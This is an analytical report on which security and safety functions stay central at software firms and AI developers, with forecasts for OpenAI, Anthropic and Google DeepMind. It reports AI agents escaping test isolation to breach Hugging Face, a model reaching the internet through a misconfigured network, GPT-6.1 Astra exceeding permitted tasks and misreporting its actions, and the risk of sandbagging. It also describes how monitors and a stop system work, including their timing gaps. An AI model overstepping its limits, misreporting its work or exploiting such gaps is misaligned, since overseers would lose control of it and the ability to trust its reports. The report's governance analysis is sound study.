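AWS concedes that central review delays releases. Its 2023 post includes a chart showing more products arriving than its security staff could review. In a December 2025 AWS News Blog post, the company again warned that applications can wait weeks or months to launch when every one needs a manual review and a penetration test. AWS was promoting an automated alternative in that post, so it probably emphasized the longer delays.

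A long queue also encourages reviewers to rush. Suppose ten reviewers have a total of 300 working hours a week, and 100 launches arrive each week. If a proper review takes six hours, they can finish 50, and the backlog grows by 50 a week. They could keep up by giving each launch three hours, but then launches that handle passwords would get the same half-length review as a change to a help page.

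The usual reply is to sort launches by risk. If 20 launches get ten hours each, 30 get three hours and automated checks handle the remaining 50, the same ten people need 290 hours in total, and the riskiest work gets more attention than before. *Application Security Review Process*, from GitLab, a company that makes software for developers, gives an example of such rules. Its top priority covers the most sensitive data, login and permissions, encryption, and products with a record of serious flaws. The lowest covers work that needs only standard secure practices. The security engineer assigns the priority and is told to choose the higher one if in doubt. This keeps the decision away from the product team, which would be tempted to call its own feature low-risk when it has a deadline.

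The weakness of sorting is that somebody has to judge the risk before anyone has examined the product. The file-sharing feature might look like a minor convenience to someone reading a one-line description. AWS suggests that its customers sort code written by AI agents in a similar way, since automated checks may be enough for many low-risk changes while riskier ones should get a human checkpoint. But it says that every feature it launches itself gets a review. It may well vary the depth of these reviews, but it doesn't publish rules for how deep they should go. The clearest sorting at Amazon is between businesses, since the cloud division reviews everything and the other businesses have not.

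Even a careful review goes out of date as services change, and Brandwine said that work done in the first review loses its value quickly. So reviewers also decide which statements about a service must always be true, and canaries test those statements for as long as the service runs. AWS measures how much of each service its canaries cover and how often they fail. Canaries can only catch problems that somebody has already thought of.

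### Automated review in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Schmidt described generative AI in application security as still at the "science stage". He expected it to eventually cut the human work by 60 to 70%. He said Amazon would use the time saved to examine services in more depth and to look at applications that nobody had reviewed before. Automation might therefore extend central review to more of the company without shrinking the team. He also said people would still have to judge whether the AI's decisions were correct. CJ Moses, another Amazon security chief, later said in KBI.Media's *Failure Isn't an Option Says CISO at Amazon* that security engineers no longer have to do 30 to 40% of what they used to. Neither source explains how its figure was calculated.

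AWS (2025) released a preview of the product, Security Agent, at the end of that year. A customer's security team sets the scope of a penetration test, and AI agents plan the attacks, carry them out and confirm what they find. AWS (2026) made the penetration testing generally available in March. According to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps*, an Amazon vice-president claimed that tests that had taken two to six weeks now took one or two days. By June, code review and threat modelling were available in preview, as Channy reported on AWS's news blog. According to AWS documentation, the agent is now part of a product called AWS Continuum and also proposes code to fix the flaws.

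AWS sells these agents to customers but doesn't say that its own launch reviews depend on them. AWS says its central testing programme was already adding generative AI in 2024, so some internal use is likely. If the agents work as advertised, they would take over the penetration test and much of a Guardian's work, because checking that a threat model and scan results are complete is easier to automate than deciding whether a risk is tolerable. The embedded part of the process could then shrink before the central part does.

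Faster tests would shorten the queue, but they could make approval more of a formality. After an agent has sent clean reports on 40 launches in a row, a reviewer may stop reading them. AWS could check for this by planting known flaws in some submissions and counting how many reach approval.

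## What AI developers' safety teams hold centrally in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and employ safety staff whose main job is to find, reduce or judge the risks of those models. AWS says its security reviewers can stop a launch, but the equivalent advisers at OpenAI can only recommend stopping one, and the chief executive decides.

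Most software flaws do their harm after release, but in 2026 AI models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still testing them. A developer therefore has to decide whether to keep training a model as well as whether to release it, and OpenAI now has different rules for the two decisions. Within three months OpenAI reorganised its safety staff, investigated an intrusion by its own models and shelved a release, so its record is unusually informative about who is responsible for what.

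### Reorganisations at OpenAI

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted the first version of its policy on catastrophic risks, which set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI, 2023). By May 2024 the company had separate heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science (work on getting a model to do what people intend) and security, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024).

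That month OpenAI's board also formed a Safety and Security Committee, whose leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had just broken up an earlier safety team (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team*, 2024). With Altman as a member, the new committee was badly placed to overrule him. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee under Zico Kolter.

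OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026) also described one executive in charge of both in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. By August, Amelia Glaese was speaking publicly as vice-president of research and safety. News of the merger came out on 11 July, before OpenAI had traced that month's intrusion at another AI company to its own models, so the merger was not a response to that discovery.

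In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to a Russian summary of that report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), other teams took over its work on biological and cyber risks, and no separate unit kept the old responsibilities. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to an update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true if the team kept its name but lost most of its specialists. Headcounts from before and after July would largely settle the matter.

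Several central bodies remained after these changes. OpenAI's statements from November 2026 mention both the advisory group and the board committee. In September, Saachi Jain was head of safety systems, a post that already existed in 2024. In October, a dismissed researcher described a meeting with the "head of safety", so someone seems to have held that title after Heidecke left.

The merged safety staff still count as central if they work on all of OpenAI's models and answer to no single product's manager. But their vice-president is also responsible for research, so one executive now weighs safety objections against research progress. Microsoft's security staff were in a similar position after 2014. The arrangement could weaken safety objections or give them more force with researchers. In August, Glaese told reporters that training runs that fell short of new security requirements could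 not proceed until they met them, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This suggests that objections gain force, but it is one remark, made just after an embarrassing incident.

### Who can approve a release at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for releasing models. It covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs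 them during development.

A covered release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the group is unsure, it can ask for deeper work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one and the risk that remains.
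4. The advisory group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The board's committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

Company leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can act without the group, which the framework says has no power to "filibuster". The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Its firmest powers are over standards. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and has the final word on whether an unclear case falls under the framework.

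OpenAI's release authority therefore resembles the sign-off described in the BSIMM surveys, with the chief executive as the risk owner. The board can also reverse a decision, which adds a check, and a public example of the board doing so would be good evidence that the check works.

Under the framework's stricter rule for Critical models, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached that level. It paused many Astra workloads but let some continue in environments that met new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first Critical model. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on whether the new requirements were the safeguards the rule required.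 OpenAI wrote both the rule and the requirements, and it was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back, and it had sometimes misreported its actions. Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

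Jain explained the decision, but the reports do not name who made it. Under the framework, it would have been Altman or someone he designated, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) describes the decision as a "seemingly unilateral" choice by the company. He credits OpenAI for it but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

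The failures Jain described weaken a safeguard the framework accepts, although they are not one of its three dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, a team may argue that a capable model is safe because it reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm. GPT-6.1 Astra's test results undermined that argument, so the case fits the framework even though nobody has published the advisory group's recommendation.

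It is also a real example of internal testing stopping a release, which AWS has not offered. But outsiders cannot tell whether safety staff overcame an executive who wanted to launch or everyone agreed. The timing was probably awkward, since the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI still had something to sell, though, because it had added two other models to the same family the week before and had more coming, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Delaying a model when the company had nothing else new to offer would be a stronger test of release authority.

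The company's fullest later statement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model "when we need more time", so the model could still be released later. The statement also requires a safety review each time a model moves to a new stage, from research to use by employees and then to customers. The resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework required the group to review every covered release, so the looser wording might mean that the group has lost a guaranteed role. It might also be looser only because the statement covers early stages of research that never went to the group.

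### Decision rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three developers' policies started with similar promises. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if protections were inadequate. All three also stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

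The details differed by 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted that year on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sent high-risk cases to the company's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of its directors. The comparison also quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for training.

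Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Its 2025 rules may therefore no longer show who decides there. The company still slows development by choice. It delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relied on TechCrunch. It is unclear whether safety staff, the chief executive or the board called for the delay.

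Google DeepMind's 2025 policy gave committees a larger formal role than OpenAI's did, because it required their approval and not just their advice. When a model reached an alert threshold, a test result that signals a possibly dangerous capability, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to review and approve the response plan. The policy's examples were the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Trust & Compliance Council at its parent, Google. It joined them with "and/or", so approval from one might be enough. Approving a response plan also doesn't necessarily include deciding whether to launch the model.

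These rules describe decision-making bodies but not who does the testing or whom the testers report to, so they cannot show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind moved safety staff into model training, as OpenAI did.

### Safety cases before training continues

On the day OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts to score better. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

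OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each jump in capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It doubts that safety cases for AI can soon match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. But the procedure it outlined is fairly concrete, and 卜 gives the steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial press.

The team responsible for the run writes the case, which has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the computers contain the model and how monitors watch it. Somebody else then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the safety lead and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, later undermines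 the case, the company is supposed to start pausing every affected run immediately.

This gives safety staff more formal power over a training run than over a release.

| | Releasing a model (2025 framework) | Continuing a large training run (2026 guidelines) |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff who write the capabilities and safeguards reports | The training team |
| Who challenges it | Safety Advisory Group | Author of the dissent report |
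| Who can refuse | Chief executive or his designate | Each senior reviewer, including the safety lead |
| Can the company go ahead if the safety reviewers object? | Yes | No, while the safety lead's veto stands |
| Role of the board | Its committee reviews, and the board can reverse | Its committee can see the case |

Suppose the dissent report for a run shows that the monitors miss a certain kind of deception. The research vice-president thinks the risk is small, but the safety lead disagrees and vetoes the run. Under the guidelines, training waits until the team improves the monitors. If the same flaw turned up in a finished model, the safety lead could advise against releasing it, but Altman could release it anyway.

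The veto's strength depends on how independent the safety lead is. If the safety lead reports to the vice-president of research and safety, as the July reorganisation suggests, two of the reviewers may be a manager and her subordinate. The chief executive can presumably also replace a reviewer. The veto might seldom matter anyway, because leaders who disagree will usually compromise first. The dissent report seems a useful safeguard against that, since it leaves a written objection for later investigators. OpenAI wants its board committee to have access to safety cases and auditors to have enough access to check them. It also wants the leaders of a run to answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

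All of this is OpenAI's account of its own plans. OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and said it expected to revise them within weeks.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the agents were taking part in an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems.

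OpenAI's staff investigated the incident with METR. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he is the company's main technical contact with METR, and he credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident. The public account of OpenAI's failure therefore came partly from outside the company.

In early October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had played a key part in investigating the intrusion, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety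 organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute. Either way, OpenAI lost people with recent experience of its most serious incident. Korbak had worried that the company would use the firings to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

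Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which models could run code or use tools that reach the internet, then assessed each job before letting it resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to deploy, and it held its largest planned run for longer. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman announced the pause himself and linked it to a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety work. By November, OpenAI's position was that frontier training should have no live internet access.

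The new controls failed at least once. On 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, a model in training found a misconfigured part of the network and gained limited internet access, even though OpenAI had been strengthening the isolation meant to prevent this. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarised the company's November statement.

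In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the seriousness of the other incidents matters more than their number.

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and said that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it stopped work across many projects, which a single research team could not have ordered for the others. This evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own statements, which carry less weight than a report from an outside investigator.

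### Testing inside and outside the company

OpenAI runs automatic tests on every covered model, and the advisory group can ask experts for slower testing. It also tests its own defences by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape the security boundaries or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

AI attackers can work constantly and at a scale no human red team could match, but their results depend on the models performing as well as they can. The 2025 framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on a safety test, as an area for research, and it tells testers to assume a conservative upper bound if they cannot rule it out. A model that holds back when it attacks its own containment would make the containment look stronger than it is, so human testers are still a useful check.

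Outside testing has grown. The 2025 framework promised independent evaluation only where OpenAI thought that a release warranted it and a suitable evaluator was available. In November 2026 the company announced agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will test whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would notice.
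- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of finished models.

The evaluators can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, depending on the assessment. This is much deeper access than a customer normally gives a penetration tester. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

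ITPro reports that the agreements give evaluators information and let findings reach the public, but it does not mention any power to stop a run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings. An evaluator in that position both helps a developer improve its models and judges them, and it might hesitate to publish something that would make it lose access. Having four organisations reduces this risk, because OpenAI would find it harder to ignore the same criticism from several of them.

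Outside testers can also cause incidents. According to a separate ITPro headline, "misconfigurations" by one testing firm, Irregular, were behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If competitors hire the same firm, one mistake in its test set-up can affect all of them. A central team at each company would still have to check how an outside test connects to the internet before letting a powerful model start.

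### Who writes the rules

OpenAI writes its main risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, centrally. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which leadership accepts or rejects. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which builds on the Preparedness Framework and explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. A regulator expects one answer from a company, which is a practical reason to keep someone at the centre responsible for that answer.

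Everyday rules for users come from other teams. OpenAI (2025) said that its platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored how people and models behaved after release, acted against violations and reported what they learned to the safety teams that work on models earlier in development. Rules stay consistent when one group both writes and enforces them, but that group can be slow to admit that a rule is failing, so its reports to other teams are important.

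By December OpenAI was also proposing limits for the whole industry. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that shared standards should cap how far AI systems can exceed human abilities, and that developers should have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing a set threshold. They proposed basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

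perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better.

The measure is simple, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom. If each company measured itself against a limit, whoever ran the measurements would have much of the power.

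### Monitoring and the stop button

At OpenAI, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the model's available reasoning and its actions for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round safeguards. Serious cases go to staff in safety, security and research. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

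*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November the company announced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job. Every job gets an ID number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the model can no longer produce output. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests, so a failure halts research instead of leaving it unsupervised.

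The 35 seconds cover only the last step. If the August targets still apply, a model could act for about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the end of the staff's review, before anyone orders a stop. A fast stop is most useful when the monitors' confidence is high enough to trigger it without that review.

OpenAI put the control in the shared software that runs its models because research code is decentralised and changes constantly. Google made a similar choice for its deployment check. Every OpenAI research job that uses agents must also link to an approved safety case, so within about six weeks OpenAI had tied at least part of its September proposal to a technical barrier. The three senior reviewers could hardly read a separate case for every experiment, so one case probably covers many jobs. Somebody then has to judge whether a new experiment fits an existing case, and if the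 researchers running it make that judgement, they regain part of the control.

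## Which functions stayed central, and what that predicts for AI safety teams

Large software firms have spent about twenty years deciding which security work belongs to a central group. The table compares their choices. The words after each colon show whether the central group does the work, sets standards, owns tools or holds a veto. "New" marks a function that a central group took up later, in some cases from scattered staff. The surveys don't track whether functions moved, so "kept" in their column means only that most firms' central groups have the function.

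| Function | BSIMM surveys | Microsoft | Facebook | Google | Netflix | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Kept: work, or a link to those who do it | Kept: work, standards | Kept: work | Unknown | Unknown | Kept: work, tools |
| Penetration testing | Unknown | Kept: work | Kept: work | Unknown | Kept: standards (picks the targets) | Kept: work |
| Offensive research | New: work | Unknown | New: work | New: work | Unknown | Unknown |
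| Policy | Kept: standards | Kept: standards | Probably kept: standards | New: standards | Mostly moved | Kept: standards |
| Shared tooling | Kept: tools | Kept: tools | Kept: tools | New: tools | New: tools | Kept: tools |
| Release authority | Kept: standards; veto unknown | Kept: standards; veto unknown since 2014 | Unknown | New: tools | Mostly moved | Kept: veto |
| Company-wide leadership | Kept | Restored in 2024, partly new | Restored in 2022 | Unknown | Kept | Kept |

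Penetration testing and offensive research have separate rows because firms treated them differently. Leadership is the only row in which anything was restored, though it is not one of the five functions.

### Patterns and exceptions

Only Netflix moved whole functions out to product teams, which can decline most of the central team's tools and still release their software. Every firm in the table has central tools, and all but Netflix have central rules. This fits the expectation that standards and tools leave the centre late or never. But central staff also still do much of the incident response and penetration testing, which were expected to move out first because specialists are scarce. The work that moved out was mostly tied to a single product, such as drafting its threat model, running scans and fixing flaws.

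Release authority varies the most, and only AWS claims something close to a veto.

Microsoft and Facebook both restored company-wide leadership, and neither clearly lost and rebuilt a technical function. Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's 2022 appointment of a chief information security officer would "strengthen our leadership and governance on security issues", in a memo quoted in Inside Business' *Meta Appoints Vice President Guy Rosen As Chief Information Security Officer*. Microsoft set up its council after a damaging intrusion. Both companies seem to have lacked someone who could compare risks across divisions, though two firms are a small sample and both were under public pressure.

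Champions programmes look less durable than central groups. Weir and colleagues found that many firms created or abandoned champions programmes between assessments, whereas central groups lasted. The comparison favours central groups because the survey excludes firms without one, but it still shows that firms drop embedded programmes fairly easily.

### Four explanations

One reason to keep a function central is that outsiders need a single contact. This fits incident response, which stayed central wherever the record is clear. In Black Duck's description of a good disclosure process, legal, marketing and public relations staff must also contribute, and they usually serve the whole company already. In its latest survey, Black Duck reports that the number of firms making it easier for outsiders to report flaws grew by more than 40%, which it attributes to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and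 US government demands. But a shared mailbox would be enough to give outsiders a single contact. The need for one also doesn't explain why Microsoft's response centre decides which flaws product teams must fix, or why scanners stay central even though outsiders never deal with them.

Ranking flaws and writing scanning rules stayed central because both benefit from a view across products. Flaws have to be compared to be ranked, and a scanning rule learned from one product is useful in the others. Black Duck notes that as security work spreads out, the central group relies on a shared reporting system to track that work. Yet few firms make full use of a view across products. In the 2023 survey, 53 of 130 firms had a map of their deployed software and its owners, and 32 tracked all their software in one system. Only 14 searched for and fixed every copy of a defect found in running software,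 and five did so for bugs found in code review. The need for this view also can't explain why AWS's central team tests single features.

Scarce skill might explain that, but it fits the rest of the table poorly. If scarcity kept functions central, penetration testing should be the clearest case, yet firms commonly buy it from outside or place it in another department. Weir and colleagues speculate that testing skills now matter more among champions than in the central group. Firms also cut scarce experts when money is tight. Black Duck blamed economic conditions in 2023 for a 25% fall in firms building descriptions of likely attacks and a 31% fall in those keeping a ranked list of them, though attack research groups kept spreading. Scarcity better explains why work leaves the central group, since a small group can't read every developer's code.

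The fourth explanation is that evaluators should not report to the people they evaluate. Research on corporate governance has developed this idea furthest, in what auditors call the Three Lines Model. The first line is the teams whose daily work creates the risk, the second is specialists who advise and monitor those teams, and the third is internal audit, which checks the other two. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which applies the model to AI companies, says that the third line should be largely independent of management and report directly to the governing body, usually the board.

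In these terms, a software security group belongs to the second line. It supplies tools to product teams and helps them fix problems, and this work depends on their goodwill. The group can easily set standards for them, but refusing a release strains that goodwill. That may be why release authority, where independence should matter most, is so rarely central in the full sense. Reporting lines add to the problem. In the 2023 survey, 67 chief information security officers were the executives nearest to a group. Eight of them reported to the chief executive and 21 to the chief information officer, whose systems they may have to criticise.

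Black Duck claims that security programmes with lasting company-wide effect have historically had a senior sponsor and kept governance and testing separate from delivery, but it doesn't say how many programmes tried something else. Project Zero is the strongest case for independence in the table, and it exerts pressure through publicity rather than a veto.

AI developers have little of a third line so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% for a board committee responsible for AI safety, and no other company exceeded 25%. A zero may mean only that a company didn't mention an arrangement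 it has. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also found little evidence that anyone checks whether developers comply with their own frameworks, rather than checking narrow technical claims.

Adding auditors would not resolve this. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for them but warns that they add friction, that senior management can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. Auditors who understand how large models are trained are probably hard to find.

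### Predictions to the end of 2028

The need for one contact and the need for a view across products are the explanations that fit the table best, so the predictions rest mainly on them. The predictions apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their percentages are judgements, not calculations. In the last column, "Inference" marks a forecast drawn from the software cases. That column also notes where others have published the idea, usually as advice.

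| Function | Prediction | Confidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Each developer has one company-wide team that receives, rates and discloses incidents, while other teams do the repairs | 90% | Inference |
| Adversarial testing and open-ended research | Training teams run routine attacks on their own models, and at least two developers have a separate group that chooses its own research targets | 65% | Weir and colleagues published the first half as speculation about software; the second is inference |
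| Policy and risk thresholds | Each developer has one set of thresholds for all its models | 95% | Inference, in line with Weir and colleagues' advice to software firms |
| Shared evaluation and monitoring tools | Each developer runs its monitoring and containment centrally, and the staff who do this work grow in number | 80% | Inference |
| Release authority: finished models | No developer's safety staff can block a release that the chief executive wants | 75% | Inference |
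| Release authority: training | At least two developers require central approval before their largest training runs continue | 60% | OpenAI proposed the rule; its spread is inference |
| Work that moves out | Training teams apply most safety training techniques and run most routine tests | 75% | Weir and colleagues advise the same for software; the extension to AI is inference |

### Incident response

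Microsoft, Facebook and AWS all kept a central response team and left most repairs to the engineers who owned the code. The case for a central response team is stronger at an AI developer, because the outsiders it deals with include regulators, evaluators such as METR and, since the Hugging Face intrusion, the victims of a test.

Central AI safety teams will probably gain the power to stop running jobs, which central software security groups seldom needed. An ordinary software flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it, but an AI agent can continue an attack while staff work out who should handle it. OpenAI's Control Room can already stop any research job.

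The prediction assumes that several teams share the same computers and models. A small laboratory with a single training team might sensibly let that team handle everything. An incident report from one of the three developers would count against the prediction if it showed that the team whose run caused the incident had also rated its severity and written the public account. Having a central team respond to incidents does not guarantee candor, since Microsoft took a long time to correct its explanation of how its key was stolen.

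### Adversarial testing and open-ended research

The main argument for moving routine attack testing out of the central safety team is automation. Once an AI agent can attack a model overnight, the training team can start the test itself, just as product teams now run security scanners. AWS is the main counterexample, because it moved the preparation for penetration testing out of the central team but kept the testing there. For the last test before an important decision, AI developers may keep the work central, as AWS did, or bring in an outside evaluator.

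It is harder to predict whether open-ended research will stay central, because no firm in the table clearly kept a central research group when security work moved into engineering teams. Google and Facebook instead created groups to study software that no single product team was responsible for. AI developers have a similar problem when several models share a weakness or an attack crosses from one system to another.

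The separate group will last only if its members can choose targets without being tied to a release date and can keep working on a problem after the model ships. OpenAI's merger of safety with research does not by itself remove that freedom, since a vice-president responsible for both could still protect it. The prediction would be wrong if two of the three developers assigned these researchers to particular models and did not replace the group within a year.

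### Policy and risk thresholds

Netflix shows that a firm can leave most security choices to its teams, but its circumstances are quite different from an AI developer's. The damage from a poorly secured application at Netflix is mostly limited to that application, while a powerful model with weak safeguards can harm people who never dealt with the team that trained it.

If laws such as California's stopped requiring a company-wide framework, developers would have less reason to keep a single policy, though different thresholds for each model would still be awkward to defend in public. The clearest contrary evidence would be one developer releasing two models in the same year under different thresholds for the same danger.

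The prediction that thresholds will stay central is the safest in the table and the least informative, because a company can keep its thresholds central and ignore them. It matters more whether anyone outside the safety and research departments checks compliance. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* advises large technology companies to make their existing auditors responsible for AI, and research laboratories without an audit team to create one.

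### Shared tools when flaws have no clear class

All five firms in the table have central tools, and Google's compiler rule is the most impressive. But its success arguably depended on engineers understanding the flaw well enough to forbid it. Few AI safety problems are understood that well, since nobody can list the functions that make a model deceive its users.

The objection is largely right, and it changes the prediction. Google's rule applies to every line of code, however often the program runs, but a behavioural test only samples what a model does. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent test runs all look clean is:

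(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model fails in 3 of every 10,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 test runs is about 5%. So after 10,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model used a million times a day could still fail 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

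Software firms already face a milder version of this problem with AI-written code. Black Duck reports a 12% increase in the use of risk rankings to decide where such code is safe to deploy, and a 10% increase in custom rules that help scanners catch its typical mistakes. Both methods rely on people to decide what counts as risky.

AI developers' central tools will therefore mostly detect problems, and staff will have to investigate them. The prediction is that central staff will grow for this reason, whereas Google's compiler rule let a few reviewers cover the whole company. Containment is the main exception. Software can check every connection a training job makes, so "no internet access" can work as a secure default. But a misconfigured network let one of OpenAI's models out, so someone still has to test the default.

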